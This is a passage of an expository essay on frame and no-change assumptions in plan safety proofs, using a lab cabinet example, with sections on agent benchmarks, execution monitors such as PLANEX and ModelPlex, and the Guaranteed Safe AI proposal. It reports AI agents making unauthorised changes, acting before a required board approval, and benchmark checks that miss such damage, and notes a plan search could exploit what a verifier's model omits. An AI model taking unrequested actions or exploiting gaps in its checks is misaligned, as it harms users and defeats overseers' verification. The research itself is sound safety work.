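Here ε is the share of new problems on which the learner may fail to find a plan, and δ is the chance that the recordings are too unrepresentative to keep failures within that share. The new problems must come from the same source as the recordings. For the cabinet with five actions, four true-or-false fluents, and ε and δ both at 0.05, about 1,600 recordings are enough. The plans' safety doesn't depend on the number of recordings. With none, the learned model has no actions, so it can't produce an unsafe plan.

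*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the guarantee to lifted models, which describe action templates such as "open valve v" instead of separate actions. Recordings of one valve then also count for the others. But if only one valve has a particular fault, a template that gives all valves the same effects is wrong.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) instead keeps track of every model that fits the demonstrations. A laboratory could use this set to choose its next trial. If some models predict that the fan keeps running after open-door and others predict that it stops, the next trial should be to open the door while the fan is running.

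### Conditional effects, hidden fluents and noise

The guarantee fails if an effect occurs only under some condition. Suppose that opening the door stops the fan only when a sample is inside. In one recording, the door opens with the fan on and no sample inside, and the fan keeps running. In another, the door opens with the fan off and a sample inside. The fan's state and the sample's presence both differ between the recordings, so the learner drops both from the preconditions. The learned model then wrongly predicts that the fan keeps running when the door opens with the fan on and a sample inside, a case that no recording covers.

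The Conditional-SAM algorithm in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) restores the guarantee for effects of this kind. In the example, a safe learner has to forbid opening the door with the fan on and a sample inside until the recordings rule out the harmful condition. If a condition can require each of the cabinet's four fluents to be true, require it to be false or leave it unrestricted, one effect has 3⁴ = 81 possible conditions. With 20 fluents, it has about 3.5 billion. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) criticises Conditional-SAM for having to reason about exponentially many hypotheses.

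Missing data are less of a problem when a fluent is recorded some of the time. The learner can keep "the fan is off" as a precondition until a recording shows the fan's state both before and after the valve opens with the fan running. This rejects more plans but remains safe. The learner can't take this precaution for a fluent that the recordings never include, such as the condition of the worn fuse. If the staff recorded only while the fuse was good, the learner will conclude that opening the valve never stops the fan.

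A single noisy observation can break the guarantee. Suppose the staff always open the door with the fan off, but a faulty sensor once reports that the fan was on before and after. The learner then drops the precondition that the fan be off and concludes that a running fan stays on when the door is opened.

Some recent methods allow for these difficulties by estimating the model instead. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents NeSyAM, which learns the probabilities of effects from incomplete observations by requiring successive states to fit together. The method in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* also handles noise. It assigns degrees of belief to possible conditions, examines only the most promising in detail, and chooses experiments to reduce its uncertainty. These methods apply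 to more realistic data than Stern and Juba allowed. But an estimate can give too little weight to a rare effect, so it doesn't by itself show that a plan is safe. Experiments with unknown effects also belong in a simulator or on a test bench where opening the valve can't release anything dangerous.

### How many trials are enough

When an effect occurs only sometimes, a single clean trial proves little. Suppose that opening the valve stops a running fan with probability p, independently each time. The chance that the fan keeps running through all of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record has only a 5 per cent chance:

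(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 3/n approximation is poor for small n. For zero cases in five, *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives an exact bound of 45.1 per cent, while 3/n gives 60 per cent. The error is negligible for the large n that a safety proof requires.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that opening the valve stops the fan at most once in 1,000 times, the laboratory needs about 3,000 trials without a stop. The proof for the cabinet also relies on open-door and load-sample leaving the fan running, so these actions need 3,000 trials each. If the fan keeps running in all 9,000 trials, the chance that it stops at some step of the plan is at most 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003, whether or not the three risks are independent.

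Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so there is up to a 15 per cent chance that at least one of them is. The laboratory can therefore have at least 85 per cent confidence in the figure of 0.003. Raising this to 95 per cent takes about 4,100 trials of each action.

If the laboratory cares about only one plan, it can do much better by testing the whole plan. After 1,000 runs in which the fan never stops, the risk per run is at most 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence. The saving is far greater for a long plan, such as the 50-valve laboratory plan, where the proof about a single valve used 99 claims.

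| | Cabinet, 3 claims | 50-valve laboratory, 99 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to rule out, per run | above 0.003 | above 0.01 |
| Trials if each claim is tested separately | about 12,300 | about 7.4 million |
| Runs if the whole plan is tested | about 1,000 | about 300 |

Both methods in the table give 95 per cent confidence. Testing claims separately takes so many trials because the laboratory has to divide the permitted risk and uncertainty among all the claims. But it can reuse the results for other plans, whereas results from running a whole plan don't apply to a plan with different steps.

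These calculations assume that the trials resemble the real run and are independent of one another. Opening the door 3,000 times with the fan off provides no evidence about a running fan. The trials of open-valve should have the door open and the sample inside, because that is the state in which the plan opens the valve. Similarly, 3,000 trials on one cabinet provide little evidence about another cabinet with different wiring. The trials are not independent if the laboratory does them all in a week when the fuse happens to be good, because they then amount to a single test of the fuse.

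Someone has to measure the fan before and after each trial to test whether opening the door affects it. If the claim is that opening the door changes nothing but the door, they have to measure everything else too.

### Comparing the whole database

Measuring everything is more practical in software. A program can copy a database before and after running a plan, then list the differences. Researchers use this method to test *AI agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. A run can fail the test because the agent made a change that nobody requested, even if it completed the task.

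AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example. It simulates everyday apps, such as those for messages, payments and music. *TabAgent* (2026) lists 750 tasks, nine apps and 457 operations an agent can call in AppWorld. In one task, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. AppWorld's tests check which database tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request, and whether each new request matches an expected share.

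In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested these checks by adding an error to correct solutions. He describes the requirement that nothing else changes as a frame condition, and traces it to McCarthy and Hayes. When he repeated the last change in each of 48 AppWorld tasks, six runs passed although they had written something twice. In the dinner task, one coworker received two identical requests. The tests missed the duplicate because they matched new requests to coworkers by name without counting them. Adding a count made the tests reject all six runs and still accept the correct ones.

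Abrich found a different gap in WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents fill in forms on the business platform ServiceNow. A script on the page set a flag when the agent changed a field that wasn't part of the task, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the flag. When WorkArena checked only after submission, it passed all 36 completed runs in which an extra field had been filled in. He designed the errors after reading the tests' code, so these results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such errors.

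*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) checks for unintended changes instead of assuming there are none. The benchmark runs on replicas of four office services. Its test program compares every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records. Each difference must match an expected change or concern a field on a short list of exceptions, such as timestamps. Any other difference gives the run a score of zero. On 224 tasks, nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 without documentation, though these scores also reflect failures to do the task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar test for 507 business cases, which compares the final database with the state that the task should produce and so catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

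Khurdi's results show most clearly how much difference a full comparison makes. He ran nine models on twenty business tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the whole database with its starting state after each run. In one task, the agent should stop and wait for a board's approval before making a change. Three models held out for the final test did damage in 20 runs of this task. The benchmark's original checks passed 18 of those runs because they examined only two columns of the database, and the damage was in others.

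Khurdi also measured how easily a single test misses damage. In his development runs, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but on average a single run of one of these was clean 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the approval task, which did damage in 5 of 32 runs, it would take about 18 runs to reduce the chance of seeing no damage below 5 per cent. He designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly common but not certain, so the figures don't show how often damage occurs in ordinary work.

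### Extra actions and missing effects

An unexpected change in these benchmarks can occur because the agent took an extra action or because a requested action had an effect that nobody listed. Only an unlisted effect makes a no-change claim false.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures extra actions with SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. The second figure falls to 4.1 per cent when it excludes tasks in which the agent should have asked a question before doing anything. SABench checks the changes the agent requested, not the whole database, so it would miss a change the software made on its own in response.

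Business software makes many such changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. A workflow lowers the employee's security clearance because he now has more than three items, and a second workflow then takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent is told only that its assignments succeeded. This is the same kind of failure as the interlock, in which one indirect effect triggers another. When agents were given a log of every changed value in the database, their success rate rose as much as sevenfold.

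A fixed script can test no-change claims separately from an agent's choices. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) used a script to make 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four kinds of database. No language model took part, so any difference in the damage came from the databases and their settings. They ran each combination once, which is enough if the result is always the same. A laboratory that runs such a script should also test its measurements by switching off a fan during a trial and checking that the change appears in the records.

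### What nobody records

A comparison of two copies can't show what happened between them. If the fan stops when the door opens and restarts before the plan ends, the first and last readings match, even though the valve may have been open while the fan was off. To test a safety property, the laboratory therefore has to compare readings after each step or keep a log of changes like the one Gupta and colleagues gave their agents.

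Whoever designs a test chooses which variables to record. Pysklo and colleagues leave out internal side effects, such as notifications and usage statistics, because they don't affect what the agent sees. This is reasonable for scoring office tasks, but the results could not support a claim that no customer received an unwanted message. Kaya and colleagues found that their original count of attempted damage had missed some kinds of update. In that count, attempts varied 4.1 times as much between databases as between language models. Including the missed updates lowered the ratio to between 2.5 and 2.9.

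Suppose again that opening the cabinet lets fumes into the room. No invariant in the model mentions the air, and the recordings contain no reading that would let a learner discover the effect. Fumes could escape in all 3,000 trials of open-door, and each trial would still count as clean. If the laboratory later installs an air sensor, it will need a new set of trials to support any claim about the air.

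## Checking the assumption while a plan runs

Suppose the laboratory fits a sensor to the fan, and the controller reads it immediately before the step that opens the valve. If the fan is running, the controller opens the valve, and otherwise the controller stops. In the cabinet with the interlock, the fan is off at that moment, so the valve stays closed. The model is still wrong and the validator still accepts the plan, but the accident doesn't happen.

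This is a simple case of *execution monitoring*, which compares the state a plan should have produced with the state that sensors report. Bench trials provide evidence about how the equipment usually behaves, while a monitor checks a no-change claim on the specific occasion when the plan relies on it.

### What one reading replaces

The safety proof for the last state needed three claims, that open-door, load-sample and open-valve each leave the fan running. The first two served only to show that the fan is on just before the valve opens. The reading shows this directly, so the proof for that state now has two lines:

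- fan-on(s₃) is true, because the sensor reports it;
- fan-on(s₄) ↔ fan-on(s₃), because open-valve leaves the fan as it was.

A reading taken before the valve opens cannot replace the second line. The sensor can correctly detect a running fan, but if the worn fuse blows just after the motor opens the valve, the valve will be open without ventilation.

The proof also has to cover the states after open-door and load-sample, when the fan may now be off. Those states are safe if the valve is still closed, so the proof needs the claims that start-fan, open-door and load-sample don't open it. These three claims replace two doubtful ones about the fan and are probably easier to defend.

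Relying on a measurement also requires premises, including that the fan doesn't stop between the reading and the opening of the valve. If a fan stops on average once in 100 hours of running, it has about a 1 in 600 chance of stopping during a ten-minute plan, but only a 1 in 360,000 chance of stopping in the second after a reading. The controller should therefore read the sensor as late as it can before opening the valve.

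Another premise is that the sensor's reading is right. Suppose again that each of the three steps has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the fan. A perfect sensor reduces the risk of an accident from about 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the remaining risk comes from open-valve. If the sensor reports a stopped fan as running one time in twenty, the risk rises only to about 1.1 per cent. But in the cabinet with the interlock, the fan is off at every reading, so the same sensor would let the valve open in one run out of twenty. A sensor on the fan's switch could be wrong every time, because the switch may stay on when the interlock cuts the power, but a sensor that measures airflow doesn't have this fault.

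### Finding the step to resume from

It is easy to decide what to check and when if there is only one sensor and one dangerous step. For longer plans, a program can work this out from the plan itself. PLANEX, an early program that did this, carried out the plans that STRIPS made for the robot at Stanford Research Institute. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, lists the reasons for building it: actions may not achieve what they should, sensors may be inaccurate, and mechanical errors may add up.

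*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the *triangle table* in which PLANEX stores a plan. Each column after the first lists the facts that one action adds and repeats each one in the rows below until a later action deletes it. The first column holds facts from the initial state that the plan relies on. STRIPS marks every fact that it used to prove an action's precondition or the goal.

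For the cabinet, we make fan-on a precondition of open-valve and add fan-on to the goal, so that the table covers safety. Marked facts are in bold.

| | Initial facts | start-fan | open-door | load-sample | open-valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-fan | none | | | | |
| Before open-door | none | fan-on | | | |
| Before load-sample | none | fan-on | **door-open** | | |
| Before open-valve | none | **fan-on** | door-open | sample-in | |
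| At the end | none | **fan-on** | door-open | **sample-in** | **valve-open** |

The column for start-fan contains the three no-change claims. Fan-on appears at the top of the column because start-fan adds it, and it reaches the bottom row only because the descriptions of open-door, load-sample and open-valve don't delete it.

To check whether the plan can continue from a given step, PLANEX looks at that step's row and every row below it, but only in the columns of earlier steps. Fikes and his co-authors call this rectangle a *kernel*. Its marked facts are the ones the remaining steps need but do not supply themselves.

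| To continue from | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| start-fan | none |
| open-door | fan-on |
| load-sample | fan-on, door-open |
| open-valve | fan-on, sample-in |
| the end (nothing left to do) | fan-on, sample-in, valve-open |

After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and continues from the latest step whose kernel is true. If the last kernel is true, the task is finished. If none is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Suppose a colleague switches off the fan after the sample has gone in, and a sensor updates the program's record. The kernels for the end, open-valve, load-sample and open-door all fail because they need fan-on, so PLANEX goes back to start-fan. Once the fan is running, the kernel for open-valve is true, and PLANEX goes straight to that step without opening the door or loading the sample again.

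PLANEX checks only marked facts. If the door swings shut after the sample goes in, PLANEX rightly ignores the change, since opening the valve doesn't require an open door. But if the modeller had left fan-on out of the precondition and the goal, PLANEX would also ignore a stopped fan.

According to Fikes, if a kernel's facts are true in the robot's actual environment and the actions have the effects in their descriptions, then the remaining steps can run and will complete the task. The second condition includes the inertia default for every remaining step. The proof for the cabinet relies on three claims about the fan before open-door, but only one before open-valve. Each check therefore leaves fewer steps over which the proof depends on inertia.

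The first condition is also easy to misread, because PLANEX tests a kernel against its stored model of the world. In one of Fikes's scenarios, a robot has to push three boxes together, and the stored model wrongly lists a door as open. The kernel that includes this entry passes, and the robot sets off. It finds the door closed and corrects the model only when it gets there. No kernel is then true, so STRIPS finds a route through two other doors. Without a sensor that updates fan-on, PLANEX would test the cabinet's kernels against the same copied value that caused the validator's error.

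The method has trouble with the interlock even with a sensor. After open-door, the sensor reports that the fan is off, and PLANEX goes back to start-fan. The fan can't start while the door is open, and nothing in the plan closes the door, so PLANEX keeps repeating start-fan. The valve stays closed, which is safe, but the plan never finishes. The sensor has corrected one fact in the stored model, but the descriptions of the actions are still wrong.

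### Deciding whether a difference matters

De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, define a monitor in the situation calculus. It supervises programs in Golog, a language whose programs can contain loops and leave choices open. The programmer adds a test of the goal to the end of the program. After each action or test, the monitor looks for outside events and does the following:

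1. It works out the situation that the outside events have produced.
2. It checks whether the rest of the program can still run to the end from there. If so, the difference doesn't matter, and the program continues unchanged.
3. If not, the monitor searches for the shortest sequence of actions that would let the rest of the program run to the end, and puts this sequence in front of it.

In their demonstration, a simulated robot builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" while a user types in disturbances. The first disturbance covers some of the blocks, but enough usable ones remain, so the monitor does nothing. The second covers the last two free "o" blocks, leaving all three covered. The monitor adds one action, moving the block on top of one "o" to the table, and the robot carries on.

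The second step of the method determines relevance by what the remaining program needs, much as PLANEX does with marked facts. Unlike PLANEX, though, this monitor doesn't detect when an outside event happens to achieve the goal. De Giacomo and his co-authors point out that it may then still add a repair and run the rest of the program.

They also assume that an outside action causes every difference and that the robot observes all such actions. They concede that robots usually see only results, and suggest a way round this in a footnote. The robot computes the expected value of each fluent from the successor-state axioms and compares it with the sensed value. For each mismatch, it assumes that a fictitious action has just changed that fluent. (In a published discussion of the paper, a questioner objected that sensors will sometimes report fluents wrongly too, and De Giacomo and colleagues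 agreed.)

In the cabinet example, this device treats an effect missing from the axiom as an outside event. The successor-state axiom predicts that the fan is still on after open-door, but the sensor reports that it is off, so the monitor records a fictitious action that stopped it. The monitor then has the right state but the wrong explanation. The axiom still implies that opening the door doesn't affect the fan and that start-fan always works, so the monitor chooses start-fan as the shortest repair and gets into the same loop as PLANEX.

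*SmartPM* (Marrella, 2013) describes a system of the same name that applies similar ideas to teamwork in emergencies, where rescue workers receive tasks on mobile devices. The system maintains an *expected reality*, the state its model predicts, and a *physical reality*, the state that sensors and people report. If the two differ in a way that could prevent the process from finishing, the system stops the main process and calls a planner, with the physical reality as the initial state and the expected reality as the goal. Marrella also proposes a version that doesn't stop the main process while the planner works.

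Marrella tested how quickly SmartPM computes repairs and how well it adapts processes. In *Intelligent Process Adaptation in the SmartPM System*, Marrella, Mecella and Sardina (2017) report validating it on a case study based on real emergency management processes. This supports the claim that planners can produce repairs for realistic processes. The accuracy of the physical reality reported to the system still depends on the sensors and people at the disaster site. In a physical model factory, Malburg, Hoffmann and Bergmann (2023) used sensor data to detect failures and automated planning to resolve them, and report that this worked in nearly real time.

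The three repair methods try to restore different things, which matters in the interlock example. Suppose that after open-door runs, someone corrects the model so that opening the door stops the fan and start-fan requires a closed door. They also add a close-door action. The door is now open and the fan is off.

| Method | What the repair has to achieve | Is it possible? |
|---|---|---|
| SmartPM | The expected state, with the door open and the fan on | No, the interlock prevents it |
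| The Golog monitor | A state from which load-sample and open-valve can run in turn | No, one needs an open door and the other a running fan |
| PLANEX | The facts in any kernel, such as fan-on and sample-in for open-valve | Yes: load-sample, close-door, start-fan |

PLANEX's more flexible goal leads to the cabinet's only safe way to finish the job, but only if the planner chooses the right kernel. If it chooses the kernel for start-fan, which now requires only a closed door, the old plan restarts and the door stops the fan again. Someone therefore has to recompute the table after correcting the model.

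### Deriving the check from the proof

A monitor can also check whether the model still fits the equipment. The ModelPlex method (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a model already proved safe and derives a formula for comparing successive sensor readings. The models describe *hybrid systems*, which combine a controller's discrete decisions with continuous physical change.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The water level is x and its maximum is m. A controller chooses the flow f, positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it, and chooses again after at most ε seconds. In the model, the flow must satisfy −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the water cannot pass the maximum before the next decision.

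ModelPlex begins with the statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the later one. This is the right condition, but it is too hard to evaluate while the system runs. So a theorem prover simplifies it in advance:

1. It replaces any number of control cycles by one, which makes the check stricter.
2. It replaces "some flow" by the flow that was actually observed.
3. It solves the equation for the water level, which gives the old level plus flow multiplied by time.
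4. It eliminates what is left of "for some" and "for every", so that only arithmetic remains.

With t for the time since the last decision and a prime for values in the later reading, the result is:

−1 ≤ f′ ≤ (m − x)/ε, and x′ = x + f′t′, and x ≥ 0, and x′ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ t′ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9 and ε is 2 seconds. The flow can then be at most 0.5 litres a second. If the controller chooses 0.5 and the level one second later is 9.4 instead of 9.5, the check fails, even though the tank is further from overflowing than predicted. Real sensors would often cause such failures, so Mitsch and Platzer also show how to build expected measurement error and disturbance into the model.

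The first theorem is that the system is safe at every reading if the first reading satisfies the conditions assumed in the safety proof and every pair of successive readings passes the check. Each passing pair corresponds to a run of the model. These runs join into a single run that corresponds to the whole sequence, and the safety proof covers every run of the model.

The theorem also assumes inertia, meaning that every variable the model never changes has the same value in all the readings. For the tank, these variables include m and ε. If a fault made the controller slower, the real ε would increase, but the formula above would still use the old value.

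Mitsch and Platzer deal with this in two corollaries. The first lets the monitor include extra variables and check that they stay constant, so it tests the no-change premise by comparing readings. The second removes the premise if the monitor tracks every variable that the model changes and every variable that the safety statement or the check mentions. All other variables, such as the water's temperature in their example, may then change freely.

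To apply this to the cabinet, take the version in which open-valve requires fan-on, since ModelPlex needs a proof that covers every run of the model. The check for open-door is:

door-open′ ∧ (fan-on′ ↔ fan-on) ∧ (sample-in′ ↔ sample-in) ∧ (valve-open′ ↔ valve-open)

The last three parts are the no-change claims for this action. With the interlock, the second part fails as soon as the door opens. The monitor doesn't require information about the interlock, the fuse or any other cause, because it compares only results. A successful check therefore doesn't depend on the completeness assumption for the step it covers. This is the main advantage of monitoring over methods that require a list of possible changes.

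The check is also stricter than PLANEX's. It fails even when the door swings shut harmlessly after the sample goes in. The laboratory loses some time to such alarms, but each one reveals a mistake in the model. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model that causes them often.

A robot's computer can carry out a correctly derived formula incorrectly. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the executable controller, and tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. They say the remaining question is whether the physical environment fits the model, which the monitors check at run time.

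### When the alarm comes too late

Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the safety property itself isn't enough, because the tank has already overflowed by the time that check fails. Checking for departures from the model gives earlier warning in many cases. In the cabinet, the fan stops two steps before the valve opens, which leaves plenty of time to respond. But if open-valve stops the fan, the first reading that shows a departure from the model also shows an open valve without ventilation.

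ModelPlex therefore has two further checks that run before a decision takes effect. The *controller monitor* tests whether the model allows the chosen action, and would block open-valve if the fan were off. The *prediction monitor* tests whether the next state would be safe even if the equipment departed from the model by a limited amount. For a water tank, the limit might be a small error in the flow, which the controller can allow for by leaving some room below the rim.

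A fan that is either on or off has no such margin. If the permitted departures include the fan stopping during open-valve, the prediction monitor will never allow the valve to open. If they don't, the monitor relies on the third no-change claim. Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model, so some assumption of this kind has to remain.

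Successive readings miss a fan that stops and restarts between them. More frequent readings shorten the gaps. A proof may be able to cover the remaining gaps if there is a limit on how quickly the equipment can change, but the laboratory has to justify that limit separately.

All of these methods can check only what the sensors measure. PLANEX checks facts that the plan's preconditions and goal use, and ModelPlex's second corollary ignores variables that the model and the safety statement don't mention. This reduces the number of sensors needed, but the model then determines what the laboratory measures, so fumes escaping from the cabinet would still go unnoticed.

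### Somewhere safe to go

A failed check helps only if the controller can do something safe next. When the fan is off and the valve is still closed, the controller can wait, as the lunar rover did in the runs that ended in a certified hold. Waiting relies on the claim that the valve stays closed in the meantime.

Once the valve is open, waiting is dangerous. Suppose the fan stops during open-valve. PLANEX finds that only the kernel for start-fan is true, so it tries to restart the fan with the valve still open, because its table contains no other repair. It would be better to close the valve first, but that requires a close-valve action in the model and a rule that gives it priority. ModelPlex allows for this kind of response by switching to a *fallback*, an action that the safety proof already covers.

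But that proof concerns the fallback in the model, and the controller uses the fallback just after the equipment has stopped behaving as modeled. The proof that close-valve works assumes that the valve's motor still has power, and therefore that whatever stopped the fan did not also cut power to the motor. This is false in the cabinet with the worn fuse, because the fan and the motor share that fuse. If it blows just after the valve has opened, the fan stops and the motor can no longer close the valve. A sensor would detect the stopped fan and the controller would choose the right action, but the valve would stay open.

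The laboratory can avoid this by giving the valve's motor a separate supply or by fitting a spring that closes the valve when the power fails. It can test either arrangement on a bench, with nothing dangerous in the valve, by removing the fuse while the valve is open. Testing close-valve only while the fan is running would not reveal the problem, because the fuse is intact in every such trial.

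## AI safety guarantees that depend on a world model

Some researchers want developers to prove advanced AI systems safe in much the way that a validator proves the cabinet's plan safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system may behave differently outside the test conditions. They propose a quantitative guarantee with three components:

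- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the cabinet, these are the planning model, the safety property and the validator. Dalrymple and colleagues call automated planners "self-verifying" AI systems, since a planner's output both reaches a goal and satisfies a formal specification. They add that classical planners can only use deterministic models with true-or-false variables.

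Under this arrangement, the AI system can propose a plan by any method, and the plan goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand or trust the system. People still have to trust the world model, because the certificate depends on that model's no-change claims. If the model omitted the interlock, the verifier would certify the cabinet's four-step plan, just as the validator did.

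### What the proposal requires of the model

The definition of guaranteed safe AI does address omissions. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, with those effects "conservatively overapproximated" if feasible. An overapproximation includes more possible outcomes than the real system has, which makes proofs harder to find but no less reliable.

This requirement is a narrower form of the completeness assumption, since it does not cover harmless effects such as the door swinging shut. The verifier still cannot check it, because the verifier takes the world model as given. A cabinet whose model omits the interlock does not meet the definition, and the certificate would not show this.

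Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The lower levels include machine-learned simulators that nobody can interpret. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. An expert who audits the cabinet's model might notice the missing interlock. A model verified against physics would help less than its rank suggests, because physics determines how current flows in a given circuit, but somebody still has to find out which circuit this cabinet has.

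At the top level there is no world model, so the specification has to hold in every possible world. A specification that covers only a program's output can meet this requirement, but one about the valve and the fan can't, because some possible worlds contain an interlock and others contain a valve that opens by itself.

The paper also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. One answer is to include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

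(1 − ε)ⁿ

The bound falls quickly as n grows, like the fan's chance of surviving a long plan. Strictly, ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. In the cabinet with the interlock, the model is wrong at the second step on every run, so ε is 1 there and the bound is zero. The formula gives a guarantee only if someone has established the error rate by other means. That rate also has to hold for the steps the AI system chooses, and a search for plans that pass the check can favour plans that depend on something the model omits.

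Another answer is that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if such systems are possible, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This shows at most that the necessary knowledge could exist, not that the verifier's model contains it. An AI system that had read the cabinet's wiring diagram could know about the interlock while the verifier's model omitted it, and could then choose a plan whose danger the verifier could not detect.

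Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues write that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". But a model makes explicit only the assumptions that someone has written in it. When the notation supplies the inertia default, an assumption such as "opening the door leaves the fan running" stays unwritten until someone extracts it from the proof.

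### Three kinds of world model

In the paper's formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The definition covers both a STRIPS-like model, where the set has one distribution that makes a single next state certain, and an ordinary probabilistic model, where the set has one distribution over several states.

A *probabilistic program* is a computer program that makes random choices, so repeated runs give a distribution of outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such programs promising as world models and suggest that language models could write them. The program for open-door might set the door's variable to "open" and do nothing else. The fan's variable then keeps its value, as variables do in most programming languages, so the program implies, as STRIPS does, that opening the door doesn't affect the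 fan. The program gives the fan a chance of stopping only if the programmer adds a random choice that can stop it.

One can also spread belief over several programs and update it from data. Suppose one program includes the interlock and has a weight of 1 per cent. The other has a weight of 99 per cent, and in it opening the door stops a running fan one time in a hundred. If the staff always open the door with the fan off, their recordings fit both programs equally well and the weights never change. The first time the fan stops as the door opens, the weight of the interlock program rises to about 50 per cent, and after a second such event to 99 per cent. But if none of the programs includes an interlock or anything like it, no amount of data can give that possibility any weight.

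A model that returns larger sets can represent *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model lists each person's possible behaviours, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. For the cabinet, a modeller could specify that opening the door stops the fan with some unknown probability between 0 and 1, and the guarantee must then hold in the worst case. The next table gives the result for the original plan if every other no-change claim in the model stays strict.

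| World model | What it specifies about open-door and the fan | Guaranteed chance that the plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS-like | Nothing | 100% |
| Probabilistic program | Nothing | 100% |
| Probabilistic program | The fan stops 1 time in 100 | 99% |
| Set of distributions | The fan's value must stay the same | 100% |
| Set of distributions | The fan may stop with any probability | 0% |

In the cabinet with the interlock, the plan is never safe, so only the last row gives a correct guarantee. That model would still certify the plan that closes the door before starting the fan. It is correct only because somebody doubted the claim about the door. Choosing a more expressive kind of model doesn't by itself remove any no-change claim. How the model treats a variable that nobody mentioned matters more, and the paper's definition doesn't specify this.

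*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) considers a guard that receives an observation and decides whether to let an event happen. If the guard has to be safe across a whole set of possible worlds, it must refuse whenever at least one of them would produce the same observation and make the event unacceptable. In all other cases it can let the event happen. Suppose the cabinet's guard can see only whether the fan's switch is on. If the fan runs in every world in the set where the switch is on, the guard lets the valve open. If the set also includes a world where the interlock has cut the power but the switch is still on, the guard refuses. Adding worlds can only remove acceptances, so including an unnecessary world may prevent some useful laboratory work, but an accident can happen if a necessary world is left out.

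### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Critics doubt that such certificates establish much about physical systems. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and uses the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 as an example. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the physical landing, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

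Much of the essay concerns precision. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus and a human body over several years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

However, a model's precision is separate from whether it omits something important. A model in which the fan may stop at any moment contains no physics of motors, yet a proof can safely rely on it for the fan's behavior. A proof based on a simulation that left out the cabinet's interlock would certify the dangerous plan, even if the simulation were exact in every other respect. Dickson's examples show that exact prediction is out of reach, which is less damaging to a proposal that requires conservative models.

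Dickson also argues that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of an inspector is the one the proof describes. To check, the inspector would need the machine's full design documents and might have to take it apart. The same problem arises when a model omits an effect. The cabinet's model leaves out the interlock, so it correctly describes some other cabinet that doesn't have one.

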